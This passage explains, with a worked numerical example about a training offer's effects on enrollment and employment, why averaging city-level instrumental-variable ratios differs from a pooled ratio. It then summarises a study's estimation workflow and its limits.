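Suppose the offer raises enrollment by 50 percentage points and employment by 10 in cities, and enrollment by 20 points and employment by 2 elsewhere. Dividing the employment effect by the enrollment effect gives 0.20 in cities and 0.10 elsewhere, so if half the population lives in cities, the ATE is 0.15. Dividing the overall effects, 6 points by 35, would give 0.17 instead.

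For the fourth step, the study develops estimators that keep the ATE within its possible range and remain accurate in large samples if any one of several statistical models is right. Separating the steps shows which assumptions each part of the answer depends on. A critic who thinks motivated people both respond more to the offer and gain more from the training is disputing the third step, and better estimators would not answer that objection. The study has few variables and mainly develops a method, so it is weak evidence that the workflow would help with a model that has dozens of variables.
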